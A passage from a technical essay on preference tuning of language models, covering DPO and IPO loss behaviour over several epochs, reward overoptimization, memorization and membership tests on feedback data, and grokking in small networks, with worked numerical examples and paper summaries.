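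One of their sample conversations shows how the two can mix. A startup invests $8,000 in the first year and half as much in each following year, and the user asks how much it will invest in the third year. The SFT model answers $8,000. The DPO model correctly answers $2,000, but then adds an unrequested total for the three years and gets it wrong ($12,000 instead of $14,000). Tunstall and colleagues chose this example to show the model's math ability. The DPO model's answer is still clearly better than the SFT model's, but it contains a confident error that a hurried judge could miss.

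Style affects scores less on multiple-choice tests. Zephyr beat the other 7-billion-parameter chat models compared on all four such tests, scoring 61.4% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. But Tunstall and colleagues give these scores only for the finished model, so the evidence for the third epoch comes from GPT-4's judgment. Answer lengths after each epoch, or human comparisons between the one-epoch and three-epoch models, would be more informative.

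### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the two answers only through the difference between their log-ratios. Write

$$h = d(x,y_c) - d(x,y_r)$$

so that the margin is βh. Suppose that the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −50 and that β is 0.1. Training can then reach the same margin in very different ways.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | h | Margin | Loss |
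|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −30 | −70 | 40 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Both fall | −60 | −100 | 40 | 4 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the chosen answer has become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely, but the loss is the same as in the row above. For 200-token answers, this only requires the probability of each token to fall by an average of 5% in the chosen answer and 22% in the rejected one.

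The loss allows this outcome but doesn't require it. As *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains, the upward push on the chosen answer has the same weight as the downward push on the rejected one. If a policy kept a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, a gradient step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more likely. The fall in the chosen answer's probability must therefore come from the parameters that a language model shares between answers. Two answers to the same prompt often share words and phrasing, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. If both begin with the same words, the probability of that opening cancels out of h, so nothing in the loss keeps it from falling.

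*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) offers a different explanation. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen answer starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, the slope is four times as steep for the rejected answer, and it grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that the rejected answer dominates training. The calculation is right, but training adjusts the parameters rather than the probabilities directly. In the policy with separate scores, the extra steepness cancels out, so the steepness can't be the whole cause.

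They trained Qwen 0.5B, a small open model, on 1% of UltraFeedback (about 600 pairs) for 100 epochs, an unusually large number. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers clearly fell, with the rejected one falling faster. Their combined probability also declined steadily. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, other answers must have become more likely.

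The loss of probability on the two texts matters little, because an answer with a log-probability of −50 would practically never appear anyway. It matters more whether similar answers also became less likely, and what replaced them. Cho and colleagues think the decline probably extends to answers close in meaning or wording, which would leave more probability for irrelevant ones.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly pushes up the chosen answer's probability. Over several epochs, as the margin m grows, the SFT term becomes stronger relative to the DPO term. With β at 0.1 and the SFT term at full weight, the gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability has magnitude 0.1σ(−m) from DPO and 1 from SFT. The SFT gradient is 20 times as large at a margin of 0 and more than 500 times as large at a margin of 4, so later epochs mostly train the policy to imitate the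 chosen answers. In the 100-epoch runs, this loss pushed the chosen answers toward a probability of 100%, and the policy moved far from its reference model.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, a variant whose loss replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture, usually half the policy's probability and half the reference model's. The mixture can't drop below half the reference model's probability, however far the policy suppresses the rejected answer. With β at 0.1, suppression alone can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin, and the rest has to come from the chosen answer. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises. In the worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability could not fall below −50.7.

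It is less clear how much the fall harms the answers. In separate runs, Cho and colleagues tested the 0.5-billion-parameter model on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow 541 instructions. The model scored 23.0 after SFT, 25.3 after ordinary DPO and 27.2 after Bounded DPO, so ordinary DPO improved on SFT despite its flaw. With one run per method and a sampling error of about 2 points, these scores are at best weak evidence that Bounded DPO is better than ordinary DPO, though it also scored higher with a 7-billion-parameter model (74.3 against 72.7).

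### When one label cancels the KL penalty

The coefficient β is supposed to keep the policy near its reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that it fails to do so when every label for a pair agrees. From the formula for the best policy, h is the difference between the two rewards divided by β. If a share $p$ of labelers prefer the chosen answer, the Bradley-Terry model sets that difference to the logarithm of the odds, so

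$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 1, the logarithm and $h$ are both infinite, so the best policy never produces the rejected answer, however strong the penalty. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, $p$ is always 1, even if only 80% of people would prefer the chosen answer.

This describes the end point of training, which a real run never reaches. Late in training, margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so ten times as many updates would add about 2.3/β to h, which is 23 when β is 0.1 and 2.3 when β is 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model after any given number of updates, but with labels like these, only stopping training firmly limits how far the policy can eventually go.

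Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the end point with a policy that chooses among three options. The data held three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They ran 18,000 updates with nine randomly drawn comparisons each, so the policy trained on every comparison about 54,000 times. With DPO, it ended up always choosing A, whatever the value of β. This confirms the mathematics, but Zephyr trained for only three epochs, and the paper has no experiments with language models.

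The argument also suggests why training a separate reward model first can reduce overfitting. The ideal reward difference for a unanimous pair is still infinite, but developers regularize the reward model or stop its training early, so its scores stay finite. Reinforcement learning then weighs those scores against the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting of the reward model crucial to the success of RLHF. DPO loses this benefit because it trains the policy directly on the labels.

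### A loss with a finite target

Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5. At that target, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is about 150 times what it was under the reference model, and training should not raise h further. In the worked example above, h had reached 40, so IPO would push it back down. The next table shows where each loss would settle if many labelers judged the same pair, again with β at 0.1.

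| Share preferring the chosen answer | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

Under DPO, the step from 90% to 99% agreement moves the policy more than the step from 50% to 90%, while under IPO, equal changes in agreement have equal effects. IPO's penalty also still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model when the labels are unanimous. If the reference model is split evenly between two answers and β is 1, an IPO policy trained on unanimous labels gives the winner 62% of the probability, while a DPO policy gives it 100%.

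Once a pair has reached the IPO target, another pass over it changes nothing unless training on other pairs has moved it away from the target. This makes IPO a natural candidate for training over several epochs. Like label smoothing, however, IPO doesn't correct wrong labels. How much of the answers' text the policy memorizes is a separate question.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out another drawback of the fixed target. IPO trains the policy toward a set improvement over the reference model, regardless of how the reference model ranked the two answers. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −70 and the rejected one −50. Raising h to its target of 5 narrows the gap from 20 to 15 and brings the loss to zero, but the rejected answer is still about 3 million times more likely under the policy. Reversing the order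 would require a β below 0.025. DPO does not stop at a fixed target and would eventually reverse the order, whether the label was correct or incorrect.

### Decline before any pair repeats

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested both losses on language models, along with SLiC, whose loss drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs and seven values of β. Every run lasted one epoch, about 720 updates. At several points during training, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries.

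Under all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With small values of β, which let the policy move furthest, most of the large models did best after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and then declined. The first 150 of those updates were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. The decline began before any pair had been repeated, so memory of repeated pairs cannot explain it, and a one-epoch limit on DPO would not have prevented it.

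A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points, so single checkpoints are not very reliable. The overall pattern is more convincing, since it recurred across losses and model sizes and, for DPO and SLiC, with a Gemma model trained on the HH comparisons. A formula from earlier work on reward models fits it well. If $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its reference model, the win rate follows

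$$R(D) = D\,(a - b\log D)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to each setting. The first term dominates near the reference model, and the second eventually pulls the curve down.

IPO was less prone to the decline and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, as the theory predicts. With the largest model, it showed little or no over-optimization. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately. For DPO, β also clearly affected how far the policy had moved by the end of the epoch, which fits the calculation above.

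These experiments also help with the Zephyr puzzle, because they show that a policy's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the answers it writes. Rafailov and colleagues compared the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin to the win rate. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better at predicting the win rate. If accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't predict the quality of the answers, perfect accuracy on the training pairs is hardly a reason to expect bad answers.

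The cause may be that the preference pairs constrain the policy so little. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and that two labelers disagree about the first two. The DPO loss is then lowest when those two are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the probability reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives both almost none and puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets compare a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the network's parameters and the course of training determine most of what the policy does on the rest.

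In the same study, win rates at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only after the fall had passed a certain point. Some decline is expected when the reference model has gone through SFT on the chosen answers, because they then resemble its typical output. Averaged over the reference model's own typical output, the log-ratio $d$ of any other policy is negative, and it becomes more negative as that policy moves away. Even a policy that improves on its reference model has to make some answers less likely. The worked example's factor of 22,000 is therefore not proof of damage.

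Length also played a part. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted how much the policy had raised its probability better for small models than for large ones, and better under a tight KL budget than under a loose one. A policy kept close to its reference model may therefore rely more on the simplest feature available. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed where the decline began but did not remove it.

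These results still conflict with Zephyr's. Both studies used the same peak learning rate, and Zephyr went through more than eight times as many updates, yet its chat scores were still rising. A bias in GPT-4 can't easily explain the difference, since GPT-4 also judged the summaries, and their scores fell. The tasks may matter more, because summarizing Reddit posts is a narrow task that the Pythia models had already trained on in SFT, while UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request. The value of β may matter too, because the early decline was typical of runs with a weak penalty. No experiment has varied the number of epochs and β together on both kinds of data.

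### Many pairs from few prompts

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) varied how many preference pairs share a prompt. They trained GPT-2, an old 124-million-parameter model, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The chosen answer was always Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected ones came from the model. They ran DPO for up to eight epochs and scored the model's continuations by how many short character sequences they shared with the original.

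| Pairs | Prompts | Best score | Best epoch | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Same sonnets as in SFT | 41.94 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 sonnets not in SFT | 41.74 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65, with five rejected answers each | 41.46 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch 0 is the model before DPO, so with 325 pairs no amount of training helped. Feng and Yang attribute this to the narrow set of prompts, which the model saw repeatedly with slightly different rejected answers. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with overlapping comparisons.

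The results only weakly support this explanation. With eight pairs per batch, one epoch on 325 pairs takes 41 updates and trains the policy on each original continuation five times. Four epochs on 65 pairs take 36 updates, with four passes over each continuation. The two runs had therefore trained for nearly the same time on the same sonnets when one was at its best and the other already showed no gain. They differed in the variety of rejected answers, but more variety should have helped, if anything. Even the larger gain is no bigger than the standard deviation of 0.28 in the SFT model's score across 20 random seeds. The loss printed in the paper also omits the reference model, so it may not be ordinary DPO. The safest reading is that none of the three datasets improved this model much.

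In the other half of the study, many epochs of DPO did no visible harm. Feng and Yang used 283,000 examples to train the model to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. When DPO started from the best SFT model, accuracy peaked in the fifth of six epochs at 90.05%, compared with 89.87% for SFT alone. Without SFT, it peaked in the seventh of ten epochs at 89.46%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the differences are small.

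DPO is risky for open-ended text because it can make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one, with the lost probability going to other answers. That can't happen in this classification task because there are only two possible labels, and any probability the wrong one loses goes to the right one. Good results on such a task after many epochs of DPO are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in chat.

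### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Some pairs in a dataset may account for more of the overfitting than others. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined this in models that answer questions about images. They trained for one epoch, and their main dataset had 180,000 pairs in which the rejected answers contained errors about the image. They estimated how easy each pair was by scoring both answers with other pretrained models and taking the difference. They then sorted held-out pairs into four groups and tracked the rewards the policy assigned to them.

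The easiest pairs had higher rewards than the hardest throughout training, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to easy examples. The gap alone isn't convincing evidence of this, since a policy that had learned the right principle would also be more confident about clear cases. Their benchmark results are better evidence that something went wrong. After DPO, a 13-billion-parameter model's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell from 67.5 to 53.5. On one measure, its hallucination rate rose from 33.9% to 45.7%, although the pairs were meant to reduce it.

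Their remedy varies β across pairs, from its normal value for the hardest to twice that for the easiest. The easiest pairs then need only half the change in log-probabilities to reach a given margin. Their gradient starts at twice the usual size but fades sooner, and it falls below that of the hardest pairs with the same h once the ordinary margin passes about 0.9. The method therefore limits how far easy pairs can move the policy in the long run, which should matter more with each additional epoch. The 13-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 61.4 on SEED-Bench and hallucinated in 32.2% of cases.

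Discarding the easy pairs worked less well than reweighting. With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs raised the score on one general test but lowered the SEED-Bench score from 57.7 to between 50.3 and 52.2. Reweighting scored higher than plain DPO on both tests.

Qiu and colleagues split the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Hallucination fell most with the second-hardest quarter. They suspect that the hardest quarter contains many errors, such as rejected answers that are correct. In text data, Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with the lowest margins were often mislabeled. Such errors are a problem when training for several epochs, because the gradients of easy pairs shrink as their margins grow. A growing share of each later update then comes from pairs that the policy still orders contrary to their labels,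 including the mislabeled ones.

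## Whether a tuned model can reproduce its feedback data

A policy can learn which of two answers won without being able to write out either one. In the village example, DPO might give the pair about the bridge a large margin, yet the policy might still word its answer quite differently from the chosen one if asked when the bridge was built. The margin can be large even when both texts are very improbable, because it compares their probabilities. Developers worry about verbatim memorization, which means reproducing a training text exactly or nearly so, because feedback data is expensive and often comes from users' conversations.

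*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic measurements of memorization across the stages of preference tuning. The experiments used models that fill in missing code.

### Near-copies and a control model

The researchers split each training example into a prompt and a target, gave the model the prompt, and had it write the most probable token at every step. They then compared the result with the target, using

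$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one text into the other}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

An example counts as memorized if the model's output is within a distance of 0.1 from the target and the output of a control model that never saw the example is not. This threshold allows up to six character differences in a 60-character line. The control is needed because any competent model can predict some code, such as a closing parenthesis, without having trained on that line. For the same reason, the researchers left out targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that resembled something in the prompt. They also searched for the target anywhere in the model's output, since models often kept writing after it. In one case the first line matched perfectly, but the extra lines would have raised the distance to 0.82.

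Pappu and colleagues applied the logic of counterfactual memorization to text instead of labels, but used a fixed control model that was not trained on any of the dataset. A model that has learned only the dataset's general style may predict a line that the control cannot, and the measure counts this as memorization.

### Training on the text and training on a score

Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote 6,554 Python examples for an invented cryptography library, so none of them could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. In 3,562 of them, the target was a random line of code, always labeled good. The other 2,992 open a file. In about half of these, the researchers replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths, most of which contain a person's name, and labeled the result good. The rest kept their original path and were labeled bad. Each invented path appeared in about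 15 examples.

The main policy was Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version directly on the examples. They trained another by reinforcement learning against a reward model that had been trained on the examples, giving this version only the prompts. They also tuned two open Gemma models with IPO, the direct method whose loss has a finite target.

| Use of the examples | Policy | Lines of code memorized | File paths memorized |
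|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The gap between the first two rows is large, but the runs differed in more than how they used the data. Direct fine-tuning lasted 18 epochs and reinforcement learning about 11, and the learning rate for fine-tuning was more than a thousand times as high. Fine-tuning also damaged the model, which solved 6.7% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard coding test, compared with 18.3% for the control. Fine-tuning for fewer epochs at a lower learning rate would probably have caused less memorization.

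The IPO comparison is weaker still, because the IPO runs used Gemma and the reinforcement learning runs used Gemini Nano-1, each with its own control. The paper also doesn't report how many epochs the IPO runs lasted. Differences in model or training length could explain some of the gap between 18.2% and 0.9%.

The file paths also cast doubt on whether the IPO figures measure only memorization. The researchers assigned the 100 paths at random, so a model that had learned only the list would pick the right one about 1% of the time. IPO did no better, at 0.6%, while the direct fine-tuning run reached 50% and had clearly stored which path belonged to which example. The Gemma models' 18% to 20% on lines of code may therefore come partly from learning how programs for the invented library usually look.

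### Why so little text passes through a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from answers it has written itself. Suppose the reward model has memorized a training answer perfectly and would give it the highest possible score. If the policy gives that answer a log-probability of −50, as in the DPO example, it would write the answer about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts, so in practice the reward model never scores it. The reward model can still give higher scores to answers that share some feature with the memorized one, but a single number per answer carries very little information about the wording of a text the policy has not written.

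Direct methods have no such bottleneck. Their loss contains the probability of every token in the chosen answer, so each epoch trains the policy directly on that text. The policy can learn to reproduce the answer but may not, because DPO can make even the chosen answer less likely. Training also makes rejected answers less likely, so a test of reproduction would hardly ever detect that a policy had stored one.

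Another run by Pappu and colleagues supports this account better than their main comparison does. They trained a reward model on the file-path examples alone, then ran reinforcement learning against it for 177 epochs with a very weak KL penalty. They still found no demonstrable memorization of the reward model's training data. Memorization rates were similarly low with larger models, a second code dataset and the HH comparisons.

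Privacy research also relies on preference data reaching the policy only through the reward model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that if developers train the reward model under this limit, the guarantee for the preference data extends to any policy tuned against that model. The guarantee would not cover data that the policy also trains on directly.

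### Text from other stages of training

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already memorized some of its demonstrations. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same examples, then ran reinforcement learning with other data. The fine-tuned model reproduced 54.8% of the file paths. After reinforcement learning, it still reproduced 54.8% with the strongest KL penalty, but 46.8% with a medium one and 12.6% with the weakest. Training with the weakest penalty also lowered the model's score on filling in single lines of code from 51% to 22%.

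The claim in the paper's summary that memorized examples mostly stay memorized is true only of the file paths under the two stronger penalties. Of 319 memorized lines of code, 43% to 47% stayed memorized, whatever the penalty.

Reinforcement learning also repeats its prompts, often many more times than preference tuning repeats its pairs. To test whether the policy had memorized these prompts, the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 epochs, it did so for fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, even with the weakest penalty. The learning rate mattered here too. Raising it tenfold nearly doubled memorization after 14 epochs.

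Edit distance may miss much of the data a model reproduces, though. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then generated a user's message and often an answer. The researchers sampled a million such texts and looked for the closest match among the 939,000 examples used for SFT. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. One output repeated an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the multiple-choice options. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.99, but its string similarity was only 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. By a conservative estimate, string matching missed at least nine tenths of the data the researchers could extract.

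They also found exact copies of reinforcement learning prompts in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve math problems. Some prompts became about a million times more likely during that training, although the objective does not reward the model for writing prompts. The million-sample search has no control model, so a close match might come from pretraining or reflect a very common type of question.

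Barbero and colleagues observed that examples with many near-copies, such as variants of one reasoning problem, seemed more likely to be extracted. However, they did not vary how often examples were repeated, and they did not try to extract the preference pairs from OLMo 2's DPO stage.

### Telling whether a pair was in the training set

A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a given text, and doesn't require the model to reproduce it. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

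Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for preference pairs. In the notation used for DPO, its score is

$$s = e^{d(x,y_c)} - e^{d(x,y_r)}$$

The score is 1.5 if tuning has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, and 0 if it has changed neither. The researchers tuned Mistral 7B on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where the chosen answer had more votes. The test's AUC was 0.93 on the DPO policy and 0.52 on the PPO policy. With the chosen answer alone, the AUC on the DPO policy was 0.80, so comparing the two answers is more informative than using either one alone.

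The DPO run lasted three epochs and the PPO run four, so extra passes over the data do not explain DPO's greater exposure. The DPO run used a learning rate about nine times as high, which may explain part of it. The result covers only the policy. The reward model used to train a PPO policy can still have memorized many labels, and releasing that reward model exposes them.

The test nearly failed on a second dataset, where the chosen text was the film review with the more positive tone. Mistral's AUC was 0.56 with DPO and 0.51 with PPO. The DPO policy had learned to order over 90% of these pairs correctly within the first fifth of an epoch, and training pairs are hard to tell from new ones when the learned rule works equally well on both.

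*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter comparison on OLMo 2, using training texts and outside texts closely matched in vocabulary and length. On data from the DPO stage, the average AUC over many tests was 0.50, which is chance level. The DPO texts occurred 1.13 times on average in the training data, so the result suggests that ordinary tests of text likelihood reveal little about preference data that appears about once in training. It does not refute the Stack Exchange result, because none of the tests compared a chosen answer with a rejected one.

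Shi and colleagues report how many times each kind of data occurred but did not vary these counts, and the counts predict detection poorly. The more effective tests had an AUC of 0.62 on web pages that occurred nine times and 0.90 on worked solutions to school math problems that occurred 1.25 times.

Two other studies do track membership signals during training, though neither uses preference pairs. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, varied the number of epochs in SFT on competition math problems. With more epochs, the model's predictions of the solutions improved more for problems it had trained on than for others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Their test compares a model's behavior on a prompt before and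 after training. It performed near chance early in training and improved as accuracy on the training prompts rose further above accuracy on new ones. It reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84, while tests based on the likelihood of a text never exceeded 0.65 on the same models.

More epochs of DPO would probably also make pairs easier to detect, since margins on training pairs keep growing. An experiment could check this with little extra compute by saving the policy after each epoch and running the pair test on every copy.

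### Shortcuts without copied text

A policy that reproduces none of its feedback data may still have learned the wrong thing from it. In an extreme case, Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, and the policy responded to every prompt with a single "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. This policy was useless, though it had memorized nothing by the edit-distance test. The examples with random targets were all labeled good, and comments made up 40% to 50% of their lines. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate this surface feature with a high score.

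Less extreme shortcuts are harder to notice. A policy that has learned to write long answers can do so without copying text from the training data. A membership test would probably miss this habit too, because it affects answers to new prompts as much as answers to old ones.

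## Grokking: generalization long after memorization

Most of the reward models and policies described so far trained for fewer than ten epochs, and many did best on new data after one or two. Some small networks generalize only after thousands of epochs, a pattern researchers call grokking. They fit their training data perfectly, stay near chance on held-out data for a long time, and then jump to high accuracy on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects grokking to the shortage of human text, since extra training on the same data might take a model from memorization to understanding. If that worked for preference data, a developer who couldn't afford more labels could keep training on the old ones.

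### A thousand times more updates

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. They trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn only from the equations how the numbers relate.

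Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in fewer than 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy improved very little before 100,000 updates and took almost 1 million to reach nearly 100%. At 512 equations per update, a million updates is about 110,000 epochs. The held-out loss rose from about the 100th update to the 100,000th before it fell again, so a developer who stopped training when that loss began to rise would never have seen the network generalize.

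The delay depended on the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks on different shares of a table of 14,400 equations about reordering five objects. When the share was around 25% to 30%, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. With much larger shares, held-out accuracy rose along with training accuracy, with little or no delay. On one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data but did not generalize within 100,000 updates, even when trained on 95% of that formula's table.

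### What grows during the plateau

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Every update used the whole training set, so one update was one epoch. Held-out accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

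The finished network turns each number into a set of angles and adds the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for a possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of five waves:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} g_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. For $c = 37$, the bracket equals 113, so every wave completes a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the weights $g_k$ are all 1, the score is 5. For $c = 38$, the waves are out of step and the score is about −2. When the researchers kept only these five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the corresponding signals from inside the network, the network did worse than guessing.

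Knowing the final algorithm made it possible to measure how much of it was present earlier in training. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the general circuit (the part of the network that carries out the algorithm) grew steadily, though the training and held-out losses hardly changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized part faded and the held-out loss suddenly dropped. The jump in accuracy therefore came after thousands of epochs of gradual progress that could not be seen in the accuracy.

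Researchers can't yet track a principle such as candor in this way. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For a preference principle, they would first have to find the circuit that computes it.

### Why weight decay favors the general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training would replace a solution that already fits the data. With weight decay, the total loss is

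$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Larger scores for the right answers reduce $L$, but they require larger parameters. A solution is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller parameters. Once a network fits its training data, it can still lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient solution and weakening the other.

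Grokking requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that gave correct answers on new data and one that gave wrong answers. When the network learned both at the same speed, the delay before generalization disappeared. When the generalizing table was less efficient, the loss on new data never fell.

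Whether memorization or a general rule is more efficient depends on the number of distinct examples. Each new example requires larger parameters to memorize, but a general rule already covers it. Suppose a rule adds 300 to the sum of squared parameters and each memorized label adds 0.1. Memorization then adds less than the rule below 3,000 examples and more above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. They confirmed that networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general algorithm did not.

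The theory also predicts that generalization can be lost. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they made no errors, then continued training them on only a small part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. The size below which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted.

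Near the critical dataset size, a few networks settled at intermediate accuracy, such as 83%. The critical size also depended on the starting point. Networks that had already generalized kept an accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. A pretrained language model also starts from earlier training.

### Grokking without weight decay

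This explanation is incomplete because the million-update run by Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay, although the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalized without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient solutions, but more slowly than weight decay does.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer a rival account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while its parameters grew larger. They argue that the network at first only reweights the features it started with (lazy training). If those features suit the task badly, the network can fit the training examples but not new ones. Later it changes the features themselves (rich training), and then it generalizes.

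To control the timing, they multiplied the change in the network's output by a constant α:

$$\tilde f(x) = \alpha\,[f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0)]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the initial parameters. With a large α, tiny changes to the parameters are enough to fit the data, so the features change late. Varying α alone could lengthen the delay or remove it, including in the transformer setup that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Grokking also required the right amount of data. Learning a quadratic function of 100 inputs takes on the order of 10,000 examples with fixed features but only about 100 with learned ones, and grokking is possible between those two amounts.

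The DPO margin has the same form, with β in place of α and the reference model as the starting point. Other things being equal, a larger β should make DPO lazier, because a smaller change in the policy produces the same margin. A sweep over β in very long DPO runs could test whether this delays generalization.

The two accounts are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the shift from lazy to rich training, which otherwise tends to come later and less sharply. But neither account covers every case. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay and fixed features. They conclude that grokking results from specific training conditions and that tuning the training settings can amplify or eliminate it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking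 Phenomenon* (2026) traces the delay to a combination of initialization, signal strength, regularization and the number of examples relative to input dimensions.

Preference tuning usually starts from a pretrained model whose features already suit many judgments about text. On the lazy-to-rich account, such a model should learn those judgments early, without a long plateau. A delay is more plausible for a principle the model can't yet represent.

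### Preference tuning and the conditions for grokking

The arithmetic experiments had an exact rule, clean labels, a large share of all possible examples and very long training, and most also used regularization. The table compares two of these runs with Zephyr's three epochs of DPO.

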